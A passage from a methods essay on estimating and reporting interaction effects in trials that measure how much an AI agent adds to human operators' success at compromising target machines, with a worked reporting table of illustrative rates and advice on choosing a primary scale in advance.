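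Reusing targets can also make an estimate more precise. If a laboratory attacks each machine in all four conditions, restoring it between attacks, it can calculate a contrast for every target and base the standard error on how much those contrasts vary. The earlier division of targets into types shows how much this could help, assuming each target always gives the same result in the same condition. With 100 targets, the interval for the contrast is +4 to +16 points if the share of team-only targets is the smallest consistent with the rates, and −5 to +25 if it is the largest. The formula for independent targets gives −6 to +26 in both cases.

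Repeating attacks on the same machine within one condition has the opposite effect, making the formula's interval too narrow. The formula treats four attacks on each of 25 machines as if they were attacks on 100 different machines.

Two methods deal with clustering. Clustered standard errors keep the ordinary estimates but calculate their uncertainty from the variation between operators, or between targets. Norton and colleagues use them to adjust for repeated records of the same person. A hierarchical model estimates how much operators vary in skill and targets in difficulty, and can account for both kinds of clustering at once. Its odds ratios describe a given operator and target, and differ from pooled ones because odds ratios are not collapsible. Averaging its predictions over operators and targets gives the four success rates and the contrast. Neither method can compensate for having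 only three or four operators, because so few provide little information about how much operators vary.

### A reporting table

Readers can check an interaction on any scale if they have the four rates, but authors often leave them out. They might report only that the agent makes the scanner 8 times as successful and the operator 2.5 times as successful. Those ratios fit the main example, where the contrast is +10 points, but they also fit an operator who goes from 10% to 25%. If the scanner and the agent still succeed at 5% and 40%, the contrast for that operator is −20 points.

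For this reason, VanderWeele and Knol recommend measuring every effect against one shared reference condition. In 2012 they proposed a standard table for epidemiologists with four parts: the effect of each combination of factors relative to one reference group, the effect of each factor with and without the other, the interaction on both scales with intervals and p-values, and the variables the analysis adjusts for. In the review of 75 epidemiological studies mentioned earlier, only one study reported an additive measure.

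The table below adapts their proposal to a hacking trial with 400 independent targets per condition. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| | Compromised | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (scanner) | 20/400 (5%) | Reference | Reference |
| Operator only | 120/400 (30%) | +25 (20 to 30) | 8.1 (4.9 to 13.4) |
| Agent only | 160/400 (40%) | +35 (30 to 40) | 12.7 (7.7 to 20.7) |
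| Both (the team) | 300/400 (75%) | +70 (65 to 75) | 57 (34 to 94) |
| Agent's effect with an operator | 75% against 30% | +45 (39 to 51) | 7.0 (5.1 to 9.6) |
| Operator's effect with the agent | 75% against 40% | +35 (29 to 41) | 4.5 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Interaction | | Contrast: +10 (2 to 18), p = 0.016 | Ratio of odds ratios: 0.55 (0.31 to 0.99), p = 0.046 |

The notes to the table should state what ran in the "neither" condition, how many attempts or hours each attack was allowed, how many different operators and targets the trial used, and whether the trial randomised both factors or only access to the agent. The note on randomisation replaces part of the epidemiologists' list of adjustments, because an interaction with an unrandomised factor such as skill means something different from an interaction between two randomised factors. A record of each target's result in each condition would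 let readers calculate the other measures and check for clustering.

The text should state both results together. For the example, it could say that the team compromised 10 percentage points more targets than adding the separate effects would predict, but its odds of success were about half what multiplying them would predict. Whitcomb and Naimi also advise researchers to evaluate interaction on both scales and acknowledge any disagreement.

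An evaluator who reports both scales can still emphasise whichever result is more convenient. Evaluators should therefore name a primary scale in the protocol before the trial starts, based on the decision the trial informs. If the decision depends on the number of extra intrusions, the primary measure is the additive interaction contrast. If the aim is to predict results on targets with other starting rates, a ratio may be better, but evaluators should specify in the protocol which ratio they will use and why they expect it to be stable. If the decision depends on whether the team's success rate crosses a threshold, the primary result is that rate with its interval, and the interaction is secondary.

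In their guidance for factorial trials, Kahan and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they expect an interaction and which groups form the main comparisons. A hacking trial's protocol could add the scale and the expected direction, which researchers seldom record. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* examined 149 reports that tested whether a treatment's effect varied between patients. In 84, the researchers said they had planned at least one such analysis in advance, but only three reports gave the expected direction.
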